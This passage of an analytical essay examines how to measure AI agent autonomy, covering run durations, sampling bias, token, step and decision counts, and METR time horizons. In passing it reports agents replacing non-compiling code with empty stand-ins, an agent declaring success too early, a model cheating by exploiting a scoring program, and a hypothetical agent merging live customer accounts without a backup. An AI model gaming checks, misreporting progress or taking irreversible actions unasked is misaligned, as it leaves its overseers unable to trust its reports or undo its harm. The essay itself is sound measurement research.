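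((1² + 59²) / 2) / 30 ≈ 58 minutes

The distortion is worse when most runs are very short. In the earlier example of 1,000 turns, 900 of which lasted 30 seconds, the mean turn is about 1.3 minutes, but a turn caught in progress lasts 14.8 minutes on average. Someone who looks at a dashboard of active agents, or asks developers about their agent's current job, will get a figure closer to 14.8 minutes.

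A dashboard usually shows elapsed time, and runs are on average halfway through when it is viewed. In the example with equal numbers of short and long runs, the elapsed times would average 29 minutes, which is close to the true mean only by coincidence. In the 1,000-turn example, the elapsed times would average 7.4 minutes, still almost six times the true mean.

A milder version of this bias affects any dataset that includes every run active during a given period. A three-day run appears in Thursday's logs if it started any time from Monday to Thursday, so it is about four times as likely to be included as a run of a few minutes. The best solution is to select runs by when they started, follow each one to its end, and censor any still going when data collection ends. If only a snapshot is available but the full lengths are known, weighting each run by one divided by its length corrects the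 mean.

### Filters on success and coverage

Many datasets exclude runs for reasons other than time. Keeping only successful runs is common, and its effect depends heavily on the definition of success. In its June 2026 study of expertise, Anthropic calls a session a verified success if a classifier judges that the person achieved what they wanted and the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. By this standard, 15% of novices' sessions succeed, compared with 28–33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher. If partial success is enough, the figures rise to 77% and 91–92%. Keeping only verified successes would therefore remove most of the sessions that the looser standard would keep.

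The strict filter could make runs look longer or shorter. A larger share of the remaining sessions would come from experts, whose prompts lead to more actions, and probably from work with slow tests, since a passing test is one way to qualify. But the filter would also remove most sessions in which the agent ran into trouble. Among sessions with errors, failed tests or repeated attempts, only 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' were verified successes. Removing these sessions could shift durations either way, because an agent that keeps failing can run for a very long time, but the user may also give up quickly. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without a line of code written, and other users 5–7%. The filter is appropriate for someone who wants to know how long successful work takes, but the durations of failed runs should appear beside the filtered results.

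Keeping only turns that contain a commit is a more drastic filter. Jellyfish's commit counts imply that at most 2% of turns below the 90th percentile of duration contain a commit, compared with up to 40% of the longest 0.1%. The filter could easily overrepresent the longest turns by a factor of ten or more.

Jellyfish doesn't apply such a filter to its durations. According to jellyfishresearch, the turn lengths include companies that haven't linked their GitHub repositories, but the data on commits and merged changes come only from companies that have linked them. Its productivity figures therefore cover fewer companies than its durations do. Companies with linked repositories may also have more automated tests, and so longer waits, but the newsletter doesn't compare the two groups.

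The restriction to interactive use probably matters more. Anthropic's two studies of Claude Code leave out runs started by a script or other program, which the June report says make up "a substantial share of activity". Nobody is at the keyboard during such a run to interrupt it or answer a question, so some of the longest unsupervised runs could be among them. Others may take seconds, such as those in which a script asks for a summary of a code change. The published figures don't show whether including these runs would raise or lower the percentiles. Anthropic says developing a way to measure non-interactive use is a priority.

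Agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models are missing because Anthropic can't reliably link their API requests into sessions. It can study individual tool calls but can't time a run. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of these tool calls. The rest come from fields such as customer service, sales and finance, where the length of a run is largely unknown.

### Record runs

The longest runs that developers announce are the most heavily selected, because someone chose them from many runs as worth publicising, and developers rarely announce runs in which the agent gave up after a few minutes. Goldman reports that the post about Cursor's week-long browser project had over six million views.

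Record run lengths also grow when people run agents more often. If the pattern in Jellyfish's longest turns continues beyond the 99.9th percentile, a product with ten times as many turns would have a longest turn about 3.5 times as long, even if the agents and their users hadn't changed. A new record is therefore weak evidence of progress unless we also know how many runs it was drawn from.

It is more useful to ask how many attempts came before the record, what the agents spent time waiting for, who intervened and what the run delivered. Three first-hand accounts are detailed enough to answer much of this. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes the browser project he led at Cursor. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) recounts how agents took 11 days to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and works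 for Anthropic, whose models he used. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes another 11-day run, in August 2026, in which agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of the theorem.

#### Attempts before the successful run

The week-long browser run came after several failures. A single agent lost track of the work and kept declaring success too early. Lin then tried running agents in parallel, letting them coordinate through a shared file, giving them fixed roles, and putting one agent in charge of everything. Each arrangement had problems that led him to redesign the system.

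Anthropic says that several early attempts at the Fermat proof failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The reported 11 days appear to start with the successful attempt, after a change of harness. That would leave out the time spent on the failed attempts, although they supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate.

Sumner's duration includes his false starts. About two minutes into the main translation, agents sharing one copy of the project began running commands that disrupted each other's unsaved changes, so he changed their instructions. Later, some agents "fixed" code that wouldn't compile by replacing it with empty stand-ins, so he changed the instructions again. He mentions no earlier failed port. But all three accounts leave out similar projects that other people tried and abandoned, so they can't be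 used to estimate how often a run like this succeeds.

#### Waiting and parallel work

None of the accounts splits its duration into generation, tools and waiting. Sumner's comes closest, with an hourly log of 6,502 commits. The agents made about 3,800 of them (59%) on May 6, including 695 in one hour, but only 55 on May 10. Commits are a poor measure of work, and by then the project had moved from fixing thousands of small compiler errors to getting slow tests to pass on six platforms. Still, the log shows that the pace varied greatly. Sumner blames some of the unevenness on a slow disk, since a single search could freeze all reading and writing for minutes. The machine also ran out of disk space and crashed several times during tests.

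In the browser project, hundreds of agents compiling code at once made the disk a bottleneck. After the agents split the code into smaller parts in a later run, they spent far less time waiting and got several times as much done. In an earlier design, agents spent most of their time waiting for the shared file, and 20 of them got only as much done as one to three would have. A week slowed by either bottleneck would contain much less work than a week in the later run.

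The durations also describe groups of agents. Sumner used about 50 workflows, scripted loops in which one agent typically makes a change, at least two look for faults and another applies the corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each. To fill all 11 days, the workflows would have had to average about 5 hours each if they ran one at a time, or 21 hours if they ran four at a time. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* estimates about two days for the initial translation and 12 hours for the compiler errors. The port is good evidence that a team of agents can make progress on a large project for hours or days, but it doesn't show that any single agent worked for 11 days.

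The Fermat run used dozens of agents and produced about six billion output tokens. At 60 tokens a second, one agent would need more than three years to write that much.

#### Who intervened

A person supervised the Bun port throughout. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the code, then tested the process on three files before running agents on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he monitored the workflows, read their output and had Claude change the process when something went wrong. He describes the project as one engineer "closely monitoring" the agents, so it would be wrong to cite it as an 11-day unsupervised run.

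Human involvement in the Fermat run was lighter. The only mathematics or code people wrote for the proof was the one-line statement of the theorem, but they occasionally told the agents what to prioritise, and a human reviewer commented on the argument for one of the main steps. Anthropic's phrase "largely autonomously" seems fair.

Only Lin makes the stronger claim that the system needed no intervention once it had started. But people had repeatedly revised the instructions between runs. One early version produced a design that could never have grown into a full browser, and Lin blamed the original specification. This suggests that the result depended heavily on work done before timing began.

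#### What the runs delivered

The Bun port has the best evidence of a useful result. Its existing test suite passed on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted, and Sumner merged about a million new lines of code. The port introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. The work before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Claude Code has used the new version since June. The developer Simon Willison (2026) found independent support for this in his copy of Claude Code, which contained the names of 563 Rust source files.

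The Fermat run also achieved its goal. The agents finished on the evening of August 17, and by the next morning the team was recompiling all 29,511 theorems outside the agents' platform. Two independent checking programs later accepted the proof. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with funding for the same task thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what computer-checked proof can now do. The code is hard to reuse. By Claude's own assessment, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word.

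The browser was the least finished of the three. Cursor never intended it for outside use, and Lin accepted a small, steady rate of errors because requiring every commit to be correct had brought the agents almost to a halt. Although it is the best evidence here that agents can run for a week without anyone stepping in, it is also the weakest evidence that they can produce something people can use in that time.

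## Counting actions and decisions instead of minutes

The accounts of the Bun port and the Fermat proof give counts as well as days, with 6,502 commits for the port and about six billion output tokens for the proof. Unlike wall-clock minutes, counts don't grow while a laptop is closed or a developer is at lunch, but every count has its own weaknesses. The main candidates are tokens, steps, tool calls and meaningful decisions, in increasing order of how much judgement they need. A script can add up the tokens in a log in seconds, while two careful people can disagree about how many decisions the same log contains. Yet decisions are closest to what most people want to know about an agent that ran alone.

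### Tokens

The number of output tokens does not depend on speed. It is the same whether the provider was busy or idle, and waiting for tests or people adds nothing to it. It also distinguishes the two one-hour runs described at the start of this discussion, since the build run would contain a few hundred tokens and the debugging run probably tens of thousands.

A token count, however, depends on how much the model writes to do the same task. On one set of exam questions, Fable wrote 1.6 times as many tokens in Codex as in Claude Code without answering any better. Tokens in a long plan that the agent never follows also count the same as tokens in the code that fixed the bug.

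Token totals are much harder to interpret if they include input, because the model receives the whole conversation again at every step. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) defines the cost of a run as all the tokens the model reads or writes, which makes sense for estimating a bill. But in TraceLab's data, Zhu and colleagues recorded 54.9 billion input tokens and only 187 million output tokens. About 96% of the input was earlier text that the provider had cached.

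The input total also grows faster than the work does. If each step adds *a* tokens to the conversation, the total input over *n* steps is:

a + 2a + … + na = a × n(n + 1) / 2

TraceLab's conversations typically grow by about 1,800 tokens a step. At that rate, an agent that rereads the whole conversation at each step reads 378,000 tokens over 20 steps and almost 1.5 million over 40, so doubling the steps nearly quadruples the total.

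OpenAI's figure of 13 million tokens for its 25-hour run illustrates the difficulty. If a single agent had produced them all as output, it would have had to write 144 tokens a second without pause, more than twice Codex's typical speed in TraceLab. The figure therefore probably includes some input tokens.

### Steps

A step count is unaffected by the length of each response, because a model call counts once whether it returns ten tokens or ten thousand. But the count depends on how the model and harness divide up the job, and researchers disagree about what a step is.

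*AgentCompass* (2026), a system for running agent benchmarks, counts one model generation, any tool call it makes and the result as a single step. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) counts the model's thought, its action and the result separately, so the same cycle can count three times.

A written counting rule prevents most of this confusion. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write programs that find bugs in code, provides a good example. It counts each model message once, by its identifier, and each tool call once, including calls that failed or never returned a result. It also warns that these totals are defined differently from the turn counter in the software that ran the agents.

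The names of logged fields can also be misleading. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) points out that verl, a library for training language models, logs elapsed seconds under the name "tool_calls". The researchers added their own counter, but they first put it in a function that the final grading also used, so it counted the grader's test runs along with the agent's.

Even a correct step count is a poor measure of how hard a task was. *AgentCompass* finds that some scientific tasks take about four steps and software repairs often take tens, which is consistent with harder tasks needing more steps, but an agent also takes more steps when it gets stuck. *SceneActBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents edit 3D scenes, describes one run in which the agent checked its work four times and succeeded in 19 steps. In another, the agent made twelve tool errors and reached the 80-step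 limit without solving anything. In a third, the agent finished in eight steps without checking the result and got the scene badly wrong.

### Tool calls

Counting tool calls tracks an agent's actions more closely than counting steps, since a step can contain no calls or several. Most turns in TraceLab's data contain very few calls, while a small share contain a great many.

| Per turn | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
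|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 8.8 | about 2 | about 21 | about 87 |
| Tool calls | 10.8 | 2 | 30 | 113 |

The percentiles for model calls are approximate because Zhu and colleagues list the calls that follow a user's message separately from those that follow a tool result. At least a quarter of turns have no tool calls at all. The mean number of tool calls is over five times the median, so the mean describes a typical turn poorly.

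Counting tool calls leaves out how long each call takes, but waiting can still inflate the count. Polling a ten-minute build can add over thirty calls to a Codex log, even though the agent's only decision was to start the build. The polling tool, `write_stdin`, accounts for about 61,000 of the 253,000 Codex calls with usable timings, or 24%, so analysts should join polls to their commands before counting.

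One call can also contain a lot of work. SyFI TraceLab split the shell commands in its larger pool of data into the programs they ran.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Shell calls | 158,610 | 264,670 |
| Programs run | 891,000 | 404,797 |
| Programs per call | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Calls that ran two or more programs | 84% | 29% |

Codex made 1.7 times as many shell calls as Claude Code, but Claude Code ran 2.2 times as many programs. The number of programs isn't a reliable measure of work either. A quarter of the programs Claude Code ran were `echo`, which just prints text. Agents often use it to label their progress. A Python script counts as one program whether it prints a date or rewrites every file in the project.

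Agents outside coding can also combine many actions in one call. *ACE* (2026) describes an agent that edits presentations and can send many edits at once. The median task took 4 model calls but 14 operations, and the means were 5.6 calls and 26.1 operations. An agent limited to one edit per call would need far more calls to produce the same slides.

### Who decides what in Claude Code

Counting decisions removes the effects of polling and packing, because a decision counts once whether it takes one call or a hundred to carry out. But the count depends on the judgement of whoever reads the log. Anthropic's June 2026 study used a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read the logs of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

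The classifier sorts the meaningful decisions in a session into two kinds. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions include which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. Each decision is credited to the user or to Claude, which gives the user's share of each kind for that session. The earlier figures of about 70% for planning and 20% for execution are averages of these shares.

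Anthropic also compared these shares with the number of actions Claude took per turn. Claude took about eight actions per turn in sessions where users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. The overall average was around ten, close to TraceLab's 10.8 tool calls. But Anthropic reports that about 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, and about one in 2,300 averaged more than 500.

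More actions per turn do not necessarily mean more autonomy. In the study, experts' prompts set off longer chains of actions than novices' did, and a long chain can follow either from a vague request that leaves the planning to Claude or from a precise one that settles the plan in advance. *Atria Dawn* (2026), which surveyed people about research projects they carried out with AI, attributes a rising number of agent actions per human judgement to each judgement having more consequences, and warns against reading the rise as growing autonomy. In 447 of the 588 tasks for which people described their most consequential difficulty, a person helped to resolve it.

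### Weaknesses of the decision shares

The shares depend on how finely the classifier divides decisions. If a user makes seven planning decisions and Claude makes three, the user's share is 70%. If the classifier splits each of Claude's decisions into two, the user's share drops to 54% for the same session.

Approval is another difficult case, because if Claude proposes a plan and the user replies "yes", either of them could reasonably get the credit. *Atria Dawn* counts choosing an AI's proposal as a human selection in its figures on who selected a project's final goal. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a study of conversations with a chatbot, the two researchers who coded the transcripts credited only the AI if the person merely acknowledged a suggestion. If the person acted on it, the researchers added codes for human action and for shared agency. Anthropic's classifier has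 to choose between the user and Claude, so a session full of approved plans could score very differently depending on how the classifier treats a "yes".

Weighting every decision equally is probably the most serious problem. Choosing a variable's name and choosing to delete a table can each count as one execution decision, so a user who makes 20% of the execution decisions may have made all the dangerous ones or none.

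Shares also don't show totals. If a user makes seven planning decisions in both January and March, while Claude's rise from three to 14 because the project has grown, the user's share falls from 70% to 33%. Averaging shares across sessions also gives a session with two decisions as much weight as one with 200.

As evidence that its classifiers work, Anthropic says they track independent usage data in the expected directions and agree with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions. It also checked the labels for type of work against automatic records, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. But such records can't show whose idea a change was. A "majority" could be anything over half, and two models could make the same mistake about an approved plan.

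It is hard for people to check these judgements. Anthropic says Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) also used a model to judge Claude Code transcripts. The model estimated how long people would have needed to do the same work, and METR had only 34 reliable labels to test it against.

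Random errors alone can't explain the difference between 70% and 20%, because they pull both shares towards 50%. If the classifier credited the wrong party for 15% of decisions, the true shares would be about 79% and 7%. A systematic error, such as a tendency to assume that plans come from people, is more worrying. The broad division of labour is still believable, particularly because *Atria Dawn* also found that people set the goals while agents produced nearly all the code and text. A change of a few percentage points from one month to the next would be much weaker evidence.

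In a single unsupervised run, nobody else is there to decide anything, so the agent makes every new decision and its share of those decisions is always 100%. Runs differ in how many decisions the agent made and how much depended on them.

### How to count decisions

Before reading any logs, the analyst should write down what counts as a decision. A workable rule is to count a choice if a competent person would have considered at least two options and the choice affects the result or the risk. Two choices count separately if someone could reverse one without reversing the other. Polling and unchanged retries don't count, but switching from one repair to another does.

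The rule for counting decisions should include choices the agent made without any sign of considering an alternative. Claude Code and Codex encrypt the model's reasoning in their logs, so a reader usually has to infer decisions from what the agent did. The rule also needs a separate category for plans that the agent proposed and a person approved.

Two raters should then apply the rule independently to the same sample of runs, including some of the longest. They need to agree both on which decisions exist and on how to label them. Suppose one rater finds 50 decisions, the other finds 45, and 40 appear in both lists. Their agreement on which decisions exist is 2 × 40 / (50 + 45), or 84%.

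For the labels, a simple percentage can be misleading when one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each rater attributes 36 of the 40 shared decisions to the agent and four to the user, and they agree on 36 labels. Observed agreement is 90%, but chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. The raters should discuss their disagreements, revise the rule and try again on new runs.

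A model can label the remaining runs if it agrees well enough with the raters on runs that nobody used to write its instructions. The test needs enough labels to estimate agreement precisely. If a model matched the raters on 27 of 34 decisions, its true agreement rate could plausibly be from 63% to 90%.

Next, the raters should grade each decision by its possible consequences. A decision is serious if a wrong choice would be hard to undo, harm someone or ruin much of the later work. The raters should judge this from what was known at the time, because a reckless choice that happened to work out was still serious.

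A single score that combines the grades depends on weights that are largely arbitrary. Suppose a run has 40 minor decisions and two serious ones. If a serious decision counts ten times as much as a minor one, the serious decisions make up a third of the score, and if it counts a hundred times as much, they make up 83%. Reporting the number of decisions in each grade avoids this problem. The counts should appear beside active time, since a reader may also want to know how long the agent had to act before anyone looked.

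People who use long-running agents seem to want this kind of information. *Atlas* (2026) interviewed researchers whose agents ran from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. The researchers said their written plans did not fully specify the choices the agents made, and one had asked an agent for a session history with clickable decision points.

### Two decisions that matter and forty that do not

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent, "Merge the duplicate customer accounts," and goes to a meeting. The agent reads the code, writes a script, tests it on a few made-up accounts and runs it. It reports 25 minutes later that it has finished.

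| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Wall-clock duration | 25 minutes |
| Active time | 25 minutes (8 generating, 17 running tools) |
| Output tokens | 18,000 |
| Steps | 40 |
| Tool calls | 46, including 12 polls |
| Minor decisions | 40 |
| Serious decisions | 2 |

The minor decisions include what to call the script, which file to read first and how to word the progress messages. The owner would never have noticed if the agent had made any of them differently.

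One serious decision was to treat accounts with the same email address as the same person. Some families share an email address, so parents and their adult children may now be able to see each other's orders. The other was to run the script on the live database without a backup, so the owner can't easily separate the merged accounts. The agent never mentioned a backup, but this counts as a decision under the rule because a competent person would have considered making one.

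If the owner had told the agent to match accounts by both name and email address and to work on a copy of the database, the run could still have taken 25 minutes, with the same number of steps and tool calls. If the original instruction to merge the accounts counts as one decision by the owner, the agent's share of all decisions would fall only from 98% (42 of 43) to 93% (40 of 43), but the number of serious decisions it made alone would fall from two to zero.

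## Estimating how long the work would take a person

The counts for the customer-account job show how much the agent decided alone, but not how difficult the job was. A person might have needed an hour or a week. The usual measure of difficulty is human-equivalent task time, which is how long a skilled person would need for the same job. METR uses it for its time horizons, the best-known estimates of how hard a task an AI agent can do.

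### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR first hires skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and work as quickly as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the durations of the successful attempts, because one slow attempt raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. For attempts of one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 8, or about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average is about 3.7 hours.

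An agent then attempts every task several times, and software checks the results. METR now launches six runs per task, while Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight for earlier measurements. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones. The curve depends on the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from four to eight. It can be written as:

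p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks that take a person time t, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of h and k are the ones that make the observed successes and failures most likely. When t equals h, p(t) is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. A curve with h = 2 hours and k = 1 fits these results exactly:

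| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The agent's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. The horizon for any success rate r is h × ((1 − r) / r)^(1/k), where h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k were 0.5 instead of 1, success would fall more gradually. The 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be seven and a half minutes.

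An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, it would solve 88% of them within three attempts, but with these results about a third would probably remain unsolved however often it tried.

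### Hours of difficulty and hours of running

The formula does not include the agent's running time. If a provider served the same model at half the speed, the model's horizon would stay the same unless more runs hit METR's time limit. METR states that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can act by itself. It adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less. An agent with a two-hour horizon might therefore spend 20 minutes on a task that takes a person two hours.

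People often confuse how long a task would take a person with how long an agent runs. Jellyfish cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, and predicts that by the end of 2026 agents will be able to run for up to four hours on a single task. METR measures task length by how long people take, so its trend can't support a prediction about running time. An agent could spend half an hour on a task that would take a person four hours, and Jellyfish had already found an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests. Four hours was also too low as a forecast of task difficulty, because METR had estimated a longer horizon for a model released in 2025.

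OpenAI's November 2026 account of its own research, *Research acceleration* (2026), categorizes tasks by human hours. Its "agent workday", however, is eight hours of continuous running by an agent, as the Russian technology site ixbt.com explains in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The average rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours of combined running time. This is possible because most researchers run at least four agents at once. It doesn't mean that the agents did 46 hours of human work.

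Adding up human hours across parallel agents is also a misleading way to measure difficulty. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. By that rule, translating Bun's 1,448 files was partly a large collection of small tasks, even if one person would have needed a very long time to do them all. Debugging the finished program is closer to what METR means by a long task, since each repair can reveal a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones would understand.

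### Where the measurements stand

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. A few weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, advised readers not to take that number literally because the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR estimated "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

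The example curve helps explain why the estimates become so uncertain. With k = 1, a model that solves 80% of eight-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 32 hours, and a model that solves 90% has a horizon of 72 hours. METR's set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the difference between 80% and 90% is about three tasks.

METR's June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were even less certain, ranging from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. On the example curve, a horizon of 11.3 hours means solving 59% of eight-hour tasks, and a horizon of 270 hours means solving 97%. Neither figure means much without the scoring rule. Counting a cheated run as a failure makes sense for someone who wants to know what work the agent will deliver, although the agent might have been able to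 solve the task without cheating.

On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work needed judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on programming tasks is therefore poor evidence that an agent can choose a research direction well.

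### Problems with the human times

Human-equivalent time does not depend on how fast the agent runs, but someone has to time or estimate the human work, and those times have their own problems.

A person's completion time is also an elapsed time. A person with the same computer would have needed about an hour for the invented build run, so human time is no better than the agent's duration for telling that run apart from the debugging run. METR asks people to work as quickly as possible, which discourages idling but doesn't make a build or a training run finish sooner. METR's summary of the method doesn't mention subtracting these waits.

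METR averages only the successful human attempts, which biases its estimates downward, as dropping unfinished runs does for agents (described earlier). Suppose three people finish a task in two, three and four hours, and two others give up after eight. The geometric mean of the successes is 2.9 hours. Treating the failures as censored and using Kaplan–Meier gives a median of four hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. For Opus 4.5, that would raise the horizon from 320 minutes to roughly 410 to 470.

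Differences between people matter more. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.5 anywhere from about 2.3 to 12 hours. The doubling time is much less sensitive, since no variation of the analysis changed it by as much as 10%. If every human time is 40% too low, every horizon is too low by the same proportion and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. For instance, if METR tended to give the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data.

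Horizons for the newest models depend most heavily on long tasks, but few of these tasks have measured times. In METR's January set, people had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 had estimated times. In the previous, smaller set, people had completed six of 14. METR has added long tasks faster than it has timed people on them, which is understandable because a single attempt at a two-week task would cost two weeks' pay and might still fail.

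People who know the code can finish a task much faster than people who don't. The bug that loses one payment in a thousand might take a newcomer a day and the person who wrote the service an hour. METR's contractors start without an employee's background, so METR says its times probably overestimate how long a professional would need for similar work in their own job. It recommends reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do a typical employee's day of work.

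Multiplying the human time for a task by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the rapid growth in earlier models' horizons.

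The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models themselves hadn't changed. METR attributes most of the movement to the new tasks and to chance. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, where the horizon can be very different. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

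A horizon therefore depends on the particular tasks, people and scoring rule used to measure it. Horizons are good evidence that Opus 4.6 can do harder programming tasks than GPT-4, whose horizon was under four minutes, but weak evidence that a model with a 12-hour horizon is better than one with a ten-hour horizon.

### Whether people give agents less autonomy than they can handle

Anthropic's February 2026 study sets its running times beside METR's time horizon for Opus 4.5. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted more than about 42 minutes, while METR estimated that Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic says that the two "are not directly comparable", because METR's figure measures difficulty under ideal conditions, with no human interaction and no real consequences. It still concludes that the two together suggest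 people give models less latitude than the models can handle.

That conclusion depends on several further premises, the first of which concerns how difficult the tasks in long turns were. If they would have taken a person about 42 minutes, they were far easier than tasks at the horizon. But METR says agents are typically several times faster than people. At seven times a person's speed, an agent would do 4.9 hours of human work in 42 minutes, and the gap would disappear. The true ratio for these turns is unknown, and slow tools took up some of the time, so the two durations alone can't establish whether there is a large gap or none.

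The median turn lasts 45 seconds, which is only about five minutes of human work even if the agent works at seven times human speed. That doesn't show that people are withholding longer tasks, because many of the things they need are small, such as a spelling correction. A developer can also split a five-hour job into ten turns and check the result after each one, so short turns don't show that the whole job was easy.

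Another premise is that 50% success is good enough to count as "handling" a task. It may be when a failure does little harm and is easy to spot, as when a test suite catches every error, but it plainly isn't when merging customer accounts. If the example curve's slope applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon would be about 75 minutes of human work at 80% success and about 15 minutes at 95%.

Success on METR's tasks would also have to carry over to everyday work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear scoring rules, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and substantially worse when people, rather than automatic tests, judge the whole result. OpenAI's account of its own research gives an idea of how large the difference is. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If we use the geometric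 midpoints of the two ranges (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), the logistic formula gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. That is less than half of METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, even though OpenAI's researchers had newer models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's horizons greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research. He finds that the gap is growing, particularly at 80% success. OpenAI's March results, 23% and 13% for the same two ranges, imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, so the horizon grew more than two and a half times in seven months. By the same formula, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Both 80% values lie far outside the ranges used to calculate them, so they are rough at best, but they show how one set of results can suggest rapid progress at 50% and very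 little at 80%.

OpenAI's results are also an imperfect measure of ability. The company warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If they moved on to harder work, the success rates understate the progress. OpenAI also reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. A researcher could reasonably leave an agent to monitor a run overnight but check its serving code every few minutes. Any unused autonomy probably differs between these tasks, and a single overall gap would hide that difference.

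Finally, the conclusion holds only if people are what limits the agent's autonomy, but Claude often stops by itself. Anthropic found that the most common reason, accounting for 35% of these stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Some of those questions were surely unnecessary, but others concerned things only the user could know. METR's agents have nobody to ask, so their results don't show what happens when an agent guesses a person's preference wrongly.

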